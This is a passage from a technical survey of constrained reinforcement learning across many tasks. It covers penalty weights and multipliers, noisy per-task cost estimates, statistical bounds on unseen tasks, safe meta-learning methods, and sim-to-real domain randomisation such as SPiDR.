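In the ten-task example, each unit of cost earns a reward of 3 in the tenth task and 1 in the others. If w is 2, the agent stays at the limit of 1 in the nine ordinary tasks but goes to a cost of 10 in the tenth. If w is above 3, the best policy has a cost of 1 in every task. Raising w further doesn't change that policy, because the positive-part penalty applies only to cost above the limit. A multiplier penalizes every unit of cost, so one that is too high drives the agent to zero cost.

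The penalty weight w must exceed the largest μ_i/p_i, where the μ_i are the optimal multipliers for the per-task limits. By strong duality, a policy can earn more reward than the best policy that meets every limit only by exceeding some limits, and the gain is at most Σ μ_i (C_i − d_i)₊. The penalty outweighs this gain because w p_i is larger than μ_i in every task. Pandit and colleagues use this argument for a single limit.

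If training adjusts the penalty weight by dual ascent, each update adds η Σ p_i (C_i − d_i)₊ to it. Each task's term is clipped at zero, so the weight never falls. An ordinary multiplier falls when there is slack, but here slack in one task should not reduce the penalty for a violation in another. RePO, a safety training method for language models, uses the same kind of clipping for each prompt.

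A weight that never falls can keep growing with no real violation, because clipped estimates tend to be too high near the limit, as shown earlier. As the weight grows, the penalty far outweighs the reward whenever a cost estimate is slightly above the limit and drops to zero whenever the estimate is slightly below, which makes the policy jump back and forth. A designer can cap the weight, or raise it only when the violation is larger than estimation error could explain.

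The usual way to choose a cap from the safety margin doesn't apply directly to the clipped constraint. No policy can have a positive-part violation below zero, so Slater's condition fails. The designer has to use the margins of the original limits instead.

Squaring the excess makes the penalty smoother but never fully enforces the limit. With a penalty of (w/2)(C_i − d_i)₊² in each task, the tenth task exceeds its limit by 3/w, so a weight of 30 leaves its cost at 1.1. The augmented Lagrangian method combines a squared penalty with multipliers. The multipliers remove the remaining excess but adjust gradually, while the squared penalty responds immediately.

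### Recomputing the weight in every round

Pandit and colleagues let the weight fall as well as rise, but without carrying over slack from the past. In their contextual bandits, the agent learns to predict the loss and the cost of each action in each context. For a given weight, it adds the weighted cost to the loss, gives the action with the lowest total the highest probability, and gives the others less the further behind they are. It then sets the weight for the round as follows:

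- If a weight of 0 already keeps the estimated cost within the limit, it uses 0.
- If even the highest allowed weight leaves the estimated cost above the limit, it uses the highest allowed weight.
- Otherwise, it searches for the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost down to the limit. If the cost jumps past the limit at that weight, it mixes the policies on either side of the jump.

The highest allowed weight is 2/δ, where δ is the safety margin. This is at least twice the largest value the optimal multiplier can have, because losses lie between 0 and 1.

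In the average version, the estimated cost is an average over all contexts, so a single weight applies to every context in a round. This version assumes that contexts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, that the agent can compute averages over that distribution, and that some policy is within the limit by δ on average. The per-context version uses only the estimated cost in the current context, so it in effect computes a separate multiplier for each task when it comes up. It works for any sequence of contexts, even one that an adversary chooses, but it needs a safe option with margin δ in every context. In both versions, the total positive-part violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds if the prediction errors stay small.

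Pandit and colleagues tested the average version for 200,000 episodes on the drone and 50,000 on the building, where the agent chooses one of eight thermostat schedules. They compared it with two other methods, one using an ordinary multiplier and the other a virtual queue, which is a running total of past violations minus past slack. As already mentioned, it had 6 to 9 times less violation than these two, averaged over ten runs. On the drone it also had the lowest regret, at 57, compared with 94 for the multiplier and 88 for the queue. Regret is the total loss beyond that of the best policy within the limit.

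Part of the difference comes from the start of training. The older methods begin with a weight of zero, and on the drone they took about 10,000 episodes to settle, which accounted for more than half of their violation. The new method settled within 1,000. After that, the older methods' weights still swung about three times as widely as the new method's, and their policies crossed the limit about four times as often on the drone and nine times as often in the building.

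These experiments test only cancellation between rounds, because the recorded violation is still averaged over contexts (600 starting states for the drone and 180 days for the building). The per-context version would also prevent cancellation between contexts, but so far only a proof supports it. Pandit and colleagues leave the extension from single choices to full reinforcement learning for future work.

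### A learned multiplier function

A table of multipliers becomes impractical if there are thousands of tasks, or a continuum of them, such as a range of friction coefficients. A neural network can instead take a description of the task as input and output the multiplier. Yu et al. and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* both train similar networks, but these take the agent's state as input and enforce a limit in every state. Replacing the state with a task description would give a multiplier for each task.

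The simplest training rule raises the network's output for inputs where the cost is above the limit and lowers it where the cost is below. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* gives three reasons why this rule is unstable. Multipliers lag behind the policy, as they do without a network. The network also generalises, so raising the multiplier in a dangerous state raises it in safe states nearby. And as the policy changes, it visits different states, and training on these can erase the network's high multipliers for dangerous states that the policy no longer visits. With tasks as inputs, the agent could become too cautious in safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones and lose its caution in dangerous tasks that rarely come up.

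The paper's remedy, called ALaM, is an augmented Lagrangian with a different way of training the network. If F is the amount by which a state's cost exceeds its limit and ρ is the weight of the squared penalty, one round works like this:

1. Improve the policy on the reward, the current multipliers and the squared penalty together.
2. For each sampled state, compute the target max(0, λ + ρF), where λ is the current multiplier.
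3. Train the network to match these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning.
4. If the overall violation is above 1/ρ, raise ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

The network gets five small training steps for every 200 steps of the policy, so the policy has time to respond. On eight benchmark tasks, with five runs each, ALaM had smaller swings in cost than an earlier multiplier network and the best overall balance of reward and cost. When the researchers kept the squared penalty but went back to the simple rule for the network, the swings grew again, so the supervised targets reduce the swings beyond what the penalty does alone.

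The proof that ALaM converges to the best policy assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one. This is generally false in reinforcement learning, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments. Yu and colleagues avoid this assumption but prove convergence only to a local optimum. Their proof requires the value estimates to change fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multipliers slowest.

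A cap on the multipliers matters even more in a network than in a table, because the multiplier for an impossible limit keeps growing and can also pull up the outputs for similar tasks whose limits are easy to meet. Yu and colleagues prove that a capped version approaches the right solution as the cap grows, which favors a high cap. Tests by Pandit and colleagues also support a high cap. In the building, where the optimal multiplier was 0.31, caps of 5 and 10 gave the same result, and a cap of 100 raised the energy loss only from 0.101 to 0.104. However, they computed their weights directly, and a high cap may cause more trouble in a network that has to learn very large values.

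### Rare tasks and noisy estimates

All of these methods need an estimate of the cost in each task, which can be very inaccurate for rare tasks. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten, so its expected cost is 1, exactly at the limit. If each update uses 1,000 episodes, a task that makes up a tenth of them gets 100, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.3. A task that makes up a hundredth gets ten episodes and a standard error of 0.95, almost as large as the limit. About a third of the time, none of those ten episodes has any cost, so the estimated cost is zero.

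An ordinary multiplier adds up signed differences, so noisy estimates that are too high and too low tend to cancel over many updates. This cancellation can hide real violations, but it also reduces the effect of noise. Methods that clip the excess or look for the worst task don't have this protection, because the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. If ten tasks are all exactly at a limit of 1, with 100 episodes each as above, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. With a hundred such tasks, it is about 1.8.

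A switching method with a tolerance of 0.2 would detect a violation among those ten tasks in about nine updates out of ten, so most of its training would go to lowering costs that are already acceptable. To avoid this, a designer can use half of the episodes to pick the worst task and the other half to measure its cost. The bias also affects published results. Guan and colleagues measured a highest cost of 25.21 over nine driving tasks with a limit of 25, and noise alone could easily have produced the excess.

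Gu and colleagues point out that a method's updates are biased if it uses the same noisy episodes to choose the weights of several objectives and to compute their gradients. The errors in the weights and gradients are then correlated, so the combined step is wrong even on average. Their method reduces this bias by averaging the weights over many updates, which makes the weights slower to react.

Multipliers for rare tasks can also be out of date. Suppose each update uses one task, drawn from the task distribution, and a multiplier needs four updates on its own task to become high enough. For a task with a probability of one in a thousand, this takes about 4,000 updates in total, and the shared network keeps changing in the meantime. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by taking one sample from every task in every iteration. More generally, a designer can train on all tasks equally often and multiply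 each task's reward by its probability. This gives rare tasks as much data as common ones without changing the objective.

Equal sampling stops helping when there are so many tasks that each one is rare. The per-context method of Pandit and colleagues computes the weight when the context appears, so it has no stored multipliers that could go out of date. But it depends on its cost predictions, which are likely to be least accurate in the contexts it has seen least often.

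## Guarantees for tasks not seen in training

A policy can meet its cost limit in every training task and still exceed it in a new one. A designer can estimate how often this happens by testing the finished policy on new tasks from the same distribution. Such a test gives an upper bound on the share of tasks in which the policy is unsafe, but it can't rule out a rare task with a very high cost. Meta-learning methods adapt the policy to each new task, and some provably keep costs within the limit during the adaptation.

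### What a sample of tasks can show

Let q be the share of the task distribution in which a policy exceeds its limit. In N independently sampled tasks, the chance of finding no violation is (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). This is less than δ if q is larger than ln(1/δ)/N. So if all N tasks are within the limit, then with confidence 1 − δ,

q ≤ ln(1/δ)/N

If none of 300 sampled tasks exceeds the limit, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the task distribution does. With 10 tasks, the bound is about 30%. If 3 of the 300 tasks exceed the limit, the bound rises from 1% to about 2.6%.

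The test tasks must be new. A policy may do well on its training tasks because it has learned their peculiarities, so safe performance on 300 training tasks doesn't give this guarantee. Choosing between policies also weakens the guarantee. If a designer tests 20 policies on the same 300 tasks and keeps one that passes, dividing δ by 20 corrects for the choice, and the bound rises from 1% to 2%.

The calculation needs only samples from the task distribution, not a description of it. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), which trains robot policies for new environments, also relies on examples because specifying a distribution over real-world environments is extremely hard.

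### Why the worst task needs a further assumption

A task that comes up once in a thousand draws has a 74% chance of being absent from a sample of 300. If it is absent, its cost has no effect on the test result. The test bounds the average cost only if the cost of a task has a known maximum. If 1% of tasks may exceed a limit of 1 and the highest possible cost is 1,000, the average could be as high as about 11.

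To cover every task, one has to assume that similar tasks have similar costs. Suppose friction ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, and changing it by up to 0.01 changes the policy's expected cost by at most 0.1. A designer can then test the policy at 41 evenly spaced values, 0.02 apart. Every possible value is within 0.01 of a tested one, so if all the tested costs are at most 0.9, no cost in the range exceeds 1.

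The number of tasks this approach requires grows quickly with the number of parameters. A grid with 41 values for each of five parameters has about 116 million tasks. The assumption can also be false. A robot's collision rate may hardly change as a corridor narrows, then jump when the corridor becomes narrower than the robot.

### Estimating the cost of each task

The bound above treats each task's expected cost as known, but a tester must estimate it from a limited number of episodes. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, account for both this estimation error and the error from sampling tasks. Stated in terms of costs, they compute an upper confidence bound on the cost in each sampled task, which is wrong with probability at most β. They then count the tasks whose upper bound exceeds the limit and derive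 a bound on q that allows for some of the confidence bounds being wrong.

How many episodes a task needs depends on what one knows about the costs. If the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, adds this much to the measured mean of m episodes:

10 √(ln(1/β)/(2m))

With β = 0.05 and 100 episodes, this is 1.22, so the task can't pass a limit of 1 even if no episode had any cost. With 1,000 episodes it is 0.39, so a task with a measured mean cost of 0.6 passes. If each episode costs either 0 or 10, the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a much tighter upper bound on the expected cost, 0.3 after 100 episodes without cost.

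The formula in the theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues is fairly loose. For 300 tasks that all pass, it gives a bound of about 2.9% at 95% confidence, even if every task's cost is known exactly. A shorter argument gives a tighter bound when the limit is fixed in advance. A violating task passes only if its confidence bound is wrong, so a randomly chosen task fails with probability at least q(1 − β). If all N tasks pass, then

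q ≤ ln(1/δ)/(N(1 − β))

With β = 0.05 and 300 tasks, this is 1.05%, so estimating the costs hardly weakens the guarantee. But tasks with costs close to the limit need many episodes to pass.

Running more episodes per task can't make up for having few tasks. A million episodes in each of 10 tasks would give very precise estimates of those tasks' costs, but the bound on q would still be about 30%.

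Schnitzer and colleagues tested their bounds on a grid world with two slippery bridges, on two simulated walking robots with varying mass and size, and on a navigation problem in which each task is a written rule about which zones to visit or avoid. They compared the certified share of successful tasks with an estimate from 10 million episodes per environment. The certified share never exceeded the estimate, and it was closest when most tasks succeeded. On the grid world, they also compared their method with the one from *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), which first learns a model of each sampled task, with ranges for its transition probabilities. The older method gave looser bounds, especially on a larger grid. The new method uses only the results of episodes, so the number of states doesn't affect its bounds.

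A guarantee on a task's expected cost suits a robot that will work in the same warehouse for months. In one-shot settings, such as a medical decision, the next episode matters more. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the next episode in a new task needs one episode from each of many tasks, because several episodes from the same task aren't independent draws. If 300 tasks with one episode each produce no violations, at most about 1% of first episodes in new tasks will produce one, but those violations could still be concentrated in a few tasks.

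### Averaged limits in meta-learning

Testing a fixed policy leaves out any learning that happens in the new task. Four meta-learning methods differ in what they limit and at which stage of the adaptation:

| Method | What it limits | Which policies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Average violation over a sequence of tasks | The final policy in each task |
| Cho and Sun | Average cost over sampled training tasks | The policies after adaptation |
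| Xu and Zhu | Cost in every task | The starting policy and every adapted one |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Cost in a new task, with high probability | Every policy tried in that task |

Khattar and colleagues consider T tasks that arrive one after another. In each, the agent runs M steps of CRPO, the switching method described in the previous section, and returns a final policy. The agent then moves its starting policy closer to the final policies of the tasks it has completed. The bound on the average violation, with limits subtracted task by task, is proportional to

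(1/√M) √(1/√T + E/T + D²)

Here E is the total error from using estimates of the best policies, and D² measures how much the tasks differ. D² is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from the tasks' final policies to the best common starting policy. If all tasks have the same final policy, D is zero. If the final policies differ, adding tasks helps little once T is large and E/T is small, because the bound is then proportional to D/√M. Halving the bound then takes four times as many steps in every task.

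Slack in one task can offset excess in another in this average, but the proof establishes a stronger result than the definition requires. It bounds each task's violation by a nonnegative number, then bounds the average of those numbers. The same bound therefore holds for the average positive-part violation, which counts tasks within their limits as zero. One task can still account for the entire average, so if the bound is 0.1 over 100 tasks, a single task could exceed its limit by 10.

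The policies used during the M steps have no such guarantee. The theory requires the starting policy to give every action at least some minimum probability, including any that are dangerous in the new task. The agent must therefore sometimes try those dangerous actions before it has learned anything about the task. Khattar and colleagues leave methods with no violations to future work.

Their experiments used a grid of ice with holes, a swinging two-link pendulum, and two simulated running robots. On the ice and the pendulum, their method reached high reward and low violation faster than simpler ways of choosing the starting policy, such as averaging earlier policies. The plots compare costs with the average of the tasks' limits, so they don't show whether each task met its own limit.

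Cho and Sun's method, Meta-CPO, samples five tasks in each round of training and adapts the policy to each task with five CPO updates. The outer constraint limits only the average cost of the five adapted policies, so costs of 5 in four tasks and 30 in the fifth would satisfy a limit of 10. Each CPO update is also designed to meet the limit in its own task, which makes such an outcome less likely. But when no small update can meet the limit, CPO takes a step that only lowers the cost, so the agent may break the limit for several updates.

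Ni and Kamgarpour credit Meta-CPO with a guarantee that the adapted policy meets the constraint in the test task. Cho and Sun themselves argue only that average performance doesn't get worse from one round to the next as long as updates are small in KL divergence, and that the same holds for cost. Their program instead measures update size by the Euclidean distance between parameters, because the software couldn't handle the KL version efficiently, and they acknowledge that this can compromise the guarantee.

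### A starting policy that is safe in every task

Xu and Zhu put the constraint on the starting policy π_φ, where φ stands for its parameters. Their training problem is

maximise over φ the average over tasks of J_r(adapted policy)

subject to C_i(π_φ) ≤ d_i + h for every task i

where h is a tolerance. The reward counts after adaptation, but the cost counts before it. The starting policy can therefore be cautious and earn little, as long as one adaptation step turns it into a good policy for each task.

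The adaptation step has a closed form, so the agent can calculate the new policy directly:

π_i(a | s) ∝ exp( f(s, a) + [A_i(s, a) − u A_i^c(s, a)]/η )

Here f(s, a) is the starting policy's score for action a in state s. A_i is the action's reward advantage in task i, which is how much more reward it brings than the starting policy's average action, and A_i^c is the same for cost. The multiplier u is the price of cost in this task, and a larger η makes the step smaller. (With several kinds of cost, each has its own multiplier.)

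Suppose the starting policy chooses between a fast and a slow action with equal probability. The reward and cost advantages are both 1 for the fast action and both −1 for the slow action. With η = 2 and u = 0, the probability of the fast action rises to 73%. With u = 1, the extra reward and cost cancel, and the probability stays at 50%.

Xu and Zhu prove that if the starting policy is safe in the new task and the step is small enough, the adapted policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The adapted policy can then be the starting policy for the next step, so every policy in the sequence is safe, a property they call anytime safety.

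Their main theorem describes a trade-off between safety and reward. It involves the quantity

V = 4γαA_max R/(1 − γ)²

where A_max is the largest cost advantage, R depends on how spread out the tasks are, and α is a constant. The designer chooses a buffer b between 0 and V and sets the tolerance h to V − b. After adaptation, no task exceeds its limit by more than V − b. The average reward is close to that of the best policies with limits of d_i − b, with a gap that again depends on the spread of the tasks. There are two extreme cases:

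- With b = V, the adapted policy meets every limit, but the theorem compares its reward only with policies that stay V below the limits.
- With b = 0, the comparison is with the true optimum in each task, but costs may exceed the limits by up to V.

V can be very large. The factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 360 when γ is 0.9 and 39,600 when γ is 0.99. If costs can't be negative and V is larger than a task's limit, no policy can keep its cost at least V below that limit. The strict case still guarantees safety if a safe starting policy exists, but there is no comparison policy for the reward guarantee. The theorem is therefore most informative when the tasks are very similar.

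Xu and Zhu tested the method on three simulated running or hopping robots and three tasks in which a robot must avoid obstacles or stay in an area. They report strict compliance with the limits, training up to 70% faster than with earlier methods, and testing up to 50% faster. The costs they report are maximums over the test tasks, but the sampling bound still applies, so even if 20 test tasks were all safe, violations would be possible in about 15% of the task distribution.

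Anytime safety also depends on information that an agent may not have. The formula uses the advantages in the new task, which an agent just starting that task can only estimate. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore describe the guarantee as assuming a known test task.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon et al., 2025) reports less favourable results from an independent test, which ran the method as a baseline on simulated robots with target speeds that were absent from training. The method earned more reward as it adapted but didn't reduce violations. These results are averages over 100 cost limits between 0 and 5. A starting policy that is safe at one limit may be unsafe at a stricter one, so the conditions of the theorem may not have held.

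### From one safe policy to a better one

Ni and Kamgarpour drop the assumption that the agent knows the new task. Their method prepares a set of policies in a simulator, then works out which one suits the real task without exceeding the limit.

The preparation starts with a large sample of tasks. Two tasks are within distance r if their rewards, costs, starting probabilities and transition probabilities all differ by at most r. The method picks the task that has the most other tasks within distance r, removes those neighbours, and repeats until only a small share of the sample remains. The chosen tasks form a cover of the distribution. For each of them, the method learns a nearly optimal policy and records its reward and cost. It also learns a single policy that stays below the limit by a margin ξ in every task in the cover. It can learn this policy with the worst-task switching described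 in the previous section.

In the new task, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the stored policy with the highest recorded reward as the candidate, and begin by running only the safe policy.
2. Compare the average reward and cost over the episodes so far with the values that the stored records predict.
3. If they differ by more than chance and the cover's inaccuracy could explain, discard the candidate and return to step 1 with the next one.
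4. If they agree for long enough, use the candidate in a larger share of episodes, chosen at random, and return to step 2.

Mixing the two policies keeps the agent safe in the same way as the fallback described earlier. If the safe policy is 1 below the limit and the candidate could be at most 19 above it, the agent can use the candidate in up to 5% of episodes and still keep the average within the limit. As the agent gathers evidence that the candidate behaves as recorded, it can rule out the worst possibilities and increase that share. Individual episodes may still exceed the limit.

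With a per-step cost between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9, a margin of 1 and a very fine cover, the first share is just under 5%. Eight more increases bring it above half. But the waiting times are long. In a run of a million episodes with δ = 0.001, the rule requires about 71,000 episodes with the safe policy before the first increase.

For the output to be within ε of the best reward, the number of samples from the new task grows, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

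C/(ξ² ε² (1 − γ)^5)

where C is the number of tasks needed to cover most of the distribution. Halving the safety margin therefore multiplies the bound by at least four. The true increase can be larger, because a smaller margin also requires a finer cover. If the tasks differ in one parameter that is spread evenly over a range, C doubles as well, and the bound grows eightfold.

Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, for some task distributions, any algorithm needs at least this many samples, up to logarithmic factors, to return a policy that is both nearly optimal and within the limit. This lower bound holds even if the algorithm can query any state and action directly, so the dependence on ξ isn't just a result of cautious mixing. Easier distributions may need fewer samples.

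Preparation helps when C is small compared with the number of states and actions, because methods that learn from scratch need more samples as those numbers grow. If tasks are spread evenly over many parameters, C becomes so large that preparation helps little.

The guarantee holds for a random new task with high probability, so it does not protect a rare task outside the cover. The overall probability of success is at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, or about 93% with δ = 0.001 and C = 100. With these values, the training algorithm's first batch would contain about 48 million simulated tasks. Only a simulator that uses very little compute could supply that many, although a designer who already knows how the tasks vary may be able to build a cover with far fewer tasks.

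The experiment is much smaller, using a 7 × 7 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding dangerous cells. Each entry into one of these cells adds a cost of 10, and the discounted cost limit is 1.5. Tasks differ only in their noise level, which is how often the agent's moves go astray. Noise levels are drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. The best route at low noise is a short one between the dangerous cells, while at higher noise it is a longer one along the edge.

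In this experiment, a policy that is safe at the highest noise level is safe at every level, so Ni and Kamgarpour used the best policy for a noise level of 0.5 as the common safe policy. They compared their method with Xu and Zhu's and with two methods that learn each task without preparation. On 10 test tasks, all four stayed within the limit, and the new method had about half the regret of the best competitor. All four started from the same safe policy, so the experiment shows that the new method learns faster, but not that it is safer. The experiment also does not test the hardest part of the problem, finding a common safe policy when no single task is the most dangerous in every respect.

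### Safety while the task is uncertain

Moeini and colleagues train a neural network that adapts without changing its parameters. Its input is the history of earlier episodes and the cost it may still incur in the current one. The constraint applies to the expected cost of each test episode separately, so a safe tenth episode can't make up for an unsafe first one. Training penalises only the episodes that exceed the limit, and adjusts a single multiplier according to the worst of them. Moeini and colleagues prove that if training converges, the resulting policy is optimal for this constrained problem. The proof doesn't cover how well the network generalises to new tasks.

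They tested this on tasks that deliberately differed from the training tasks. In one environment, the agent moves through a 9 × 9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles and learns where they are only by stepping on them. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. Over successive episodes, reward rose and cost fell, and nearly all episodes stayed within the chosen limit. The results are averages over test tasks, so the agent may have done much worse on a few of them.

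Li and colleagues use the agent's belief about its task to estimate the probability of never entering an unsafe state. Their agent has one policy for reward and another for safety. Before each step, it estimates the safety of the reward policy's proposed action, and if the estimate is too low, it takes the safety policy's action instead. In practice, the estimate covers an episode of random length, because the probability of staying safe forever is harder to learn. If γ_h, the discount factor for safety, is 0.99, the episode ends with probability 1% after each step, so the estimate can be high even when there are dangers hundreds of steps away.

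In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 while keeping its speed below 1.5. After training on 100 target speeds, the agent had almost no violations on 30 new ones, and plots for five individual targets show the same result. A method that combined task inference with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier had fewer violations than one with no safety mechanism, but its violations were not close to zero. However, the speed limit was the same in every task and the agent could observe its own speed, so it had to infer the task to earn reward but not to know what was unsafe. A harder test would include actions that are safe in one task and dangerous in another.

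*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) applies CVaR to the agent's belief about a hidden parameter, such as an object's physical properties. Limiting CVaR, the mean over the worst share of possibilities, also limits the probability of a violation, by the same argument as for CVaR over tasks. The controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and acts, so the risk accumulates across plans. If each plan has at most a 0.1% chance of a violation, the proven upper bound for 100 plans is 10%. These probabilities are weighted by the agent's belief, as is the safety value of Li and colleagues, so they don't guarantee safety in every task.

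### When the task distribution changes

All the sampling guarantees assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the samples. If the share of violating tasks was at most q and a change in the distribution makes them at most w times as likely, their new share is at most wq, so a bound of 1% becomes 5% when w is 5. If the change introduces tasks that did not occur before, the old sample gives no information about them. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest including a measured amount of change in the guarantee, but leave this to future work.

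Khattar and colleagues' bound holds for any given sequence of tasks, so it remains valid if the source of the tasks changes. If the tasks become less alike, though, D grows and the bound becomes weaker. They also analyse a version in which the best starting policy moves over time, and its bound grows with the total distance that policy moves. Slow drift therefore weakens this bound much less than repeated jumps do.

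The evidence for Meta-CPO is experimental. Cho and Sun trained a robot to drive around circles with radii of 0.7 to 1.0 and 3 to 7 hazards, then tested it on circles with radii of 1.2 to 1.5 and 7 to 12 hazards. They also lowered the cost limit from 10 to 5. In plots averaged over three training runs, Meta-CPO adapted to a cost below the new limit, while the other methods were unstable or stayed above it.

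Xu and Zhu's constraint doesn't involve task probabilities. If rare tasks become common, a starting policy that is safe in every task in the family remains safe, and only the average reward changes. This holds only if the constraint was enforced in every task, including the rare ones, and training on a sample of tasks can't ensure that. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks outside the original family.

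Ni and Kamgarpour's method gives some protection against new tasks, because the common safe policy stays below the limit by a margin. When γ is 0.9, a difference of r between two tasks can change a policy's discounted cost by up to 190r. A margin of 1 therefore protects against tasks within about 0.005 of one in the cover, or half a percentage point in a transition probability. Most differences of that size would have a much smaller effect, but the guarantee has to hold in the worst case. If a task outside the cover becomes more common, the probability of failure rises with it. Ni and Kamgarpour, too, leave changes in the task distribution to future work.

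Some methods model how tasks or conditions change. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) assumes that each task depends on the one before it, as in a Markov chain. It learns which starting parameters to use next, given the current task, and makes unsafe actions very unlikely. This protects the agent from its first step onward if it can recognise which actions are unsafe. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts how conditions will change between episodes and adjusts the safety constraints in advance. A delivery robot could slow down before an expected frost instead of after its first skid, but it would be unprepared for a frost that the forecast missed.

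## One system with unknown dynamics

Engineers often train robots in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. They rarely know the real machine's friction, mass or control delay exactly, so they can treat each possible setting of the simulator as a task. Unlike the ten office buildings, these tasks will never all occur, because the real floor has only one friction coefficient. Here p_i is the engineer's degree of belief that setting i is the right one.

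With only one robot, a policy can meet an average constraint and still leave a chance that the robot exceeds the limit for its whole working life. Suppose there are ten equally likely friction values, and a policy causes no collisions at nine of them and 10 per shift at the tenth. Its average of 1 collision per shift meets a limit of 1, but the robot has a 90% chance of never colliding and a 10% chance of colliding 10 times every shift. The earlier bound from Markov's inequality still applies, but it now limits only the probability the engineer should assign to a high cost. If the engineer's beliefs are wrong, the bound guarantees nothing about the robot.

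If a manufacturer has thousands of robots that differ in friction, the average is again taken over real machines. But if all the robots share an unknown property, such as the grip of a new tyre, they will all be safe or all be unsafe.

### Domain randomisation with an averaged limit

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many simulator settings at once. The program draws settings ξ from a distribution, runs the policy in each, and learns from the pooled results. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a cost limit in the most direct way:

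maximise over π E_ξ[J_r(π, ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_c(π, ξ)] ≤ d

In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) call this kind of averaging risk-neutral because a dangerous setting counts only in proportion to its probability. The policy in As and colleagues' work also sees only the current state, not the task, but its cost can still be concentrated in the settings where the same behaviour is most dangerous.

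The appendix to *SPiDR* gives an example in which a policy meets the averaged limit but is unsafe on the real system. An agent chooses action A or B once. It then stays forever in either a busy state, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, or an idle state with neither. With γ = 0.9, entering the busy state after the first step adds up to a discounted cost of 9. With one choice of the example's parameters, the limit is 5.4 and the two actions compare as follows:

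| Action | Chance of busy state, simulated | Cost, simulated | Chance of busy state, real | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5.4 | 70% | 6.3 |
| B | 50% | 4.5 | 60% | 5.4 |

Reward equals cost, so training produces a policy that chooses A, whose cost is exactly at the limit in simulation but 0.9 above it on the real system. The only safe policy there is to choose B every time.

As and colleagues attribute the failure partly to averaging and partly to the mismatch between simulation and reality. In this example, however, averaging does not contribute. Every simulated setting has the same probabilities, so the average cost equals the cost in each setting, and a limit on the worst setting would also have allowed A. In the friction example, by contrast, averaging alone causes the failure, because one of the ten settings matches the real floor perfectly and the averaged limit still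 allows the unsafe policy.

Most real failures probably combine the two. The gap between real and simulated cost splits into two parts:

real cost − average simulated cost = (cost in the closest setting − average simulated cost) + (real cost − cost in the closest setting)

The first bracket is the part due to averaging, and the second is simulator error. The friction example gives 9 + 0 if the floor is the slippery one, and the appendix example gives 0 + 0.9. Limiting the cost in every simulated setting removes the danger from averaging but does not reduce simulator error.

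### A penalty for disagreement between simulations

SPiDR, which stands for sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation, raises the simulated cost until it is at least as high as the real one. As and colleagues prove a bound that is equivalent to

real cost ≤ E_ξ[ Σ γ^t ( c_t + γ L D_ξ(s_t, a_t) ) ]

The sum covers the steps of one run of the policy in setting ξ. D_ξ(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. L is the most that future cost on the real system can change per unit of distance between states. In the appendix example, the busy and idle states are one unit apart and have future costs of 10 and 0, so L is 10. A tenth of the probability must move one unit, so D is 0.1. The extra term is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9, which equals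 the difference between the real and simulated costs.

Computing D requires data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the simulations disagree. At each step of a simulated run, the program does the following:

1. Simulate the chosen action in the current setting to continue the run.
2. Simulate the same action from the same state in n other settings.
3. Add up the variances of the n predictions over all components of the state, such as positions and speeds. Call the total v.
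4. Record a cost of c + λv instead of c, where λ is a fixed weight.

Any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the inflated costs. In tests on three simulated robots, eight extra settings were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using up to 32 barely increased the training time.

SPiDR still limits only the average of the inflated costs over the settings. This is safe in theory because each inflated cost is an upper bound on the cost on the real system, so their average is too. The inflated cost may exceed d in some settings without making the real system unsafe.

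The argument works only if λv is at least as large as the true error term. As and colleagues prove that disagreement bounds the error up to constants, plus some terms that shrink as n grows and one that doesn't. The term that doesn't shrink reflects how far the real dynamics may lie from the average of the simulated dynamics. If every setting leaves out the same physical effect, the predictions can agree closely and all be wrong.

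In the appendix example, the result depends heavily on λ. With many samples, v is 0.24 for action A and 0.25 for action B, only because the next state is random, so B, the safe action, gets a slightly higher penalty. Training chooses B every time only when λ is exactly 3.6. With a smaller λ, the best policy sometimes chooses A and exceeds the real limit, and with a larger λ, no policy meets the simulated limit.

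### Tests of SPiDR

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then tested them in five trials on a remote-controlled car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so harder collisions had a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. They report most costs and rewards as plots.

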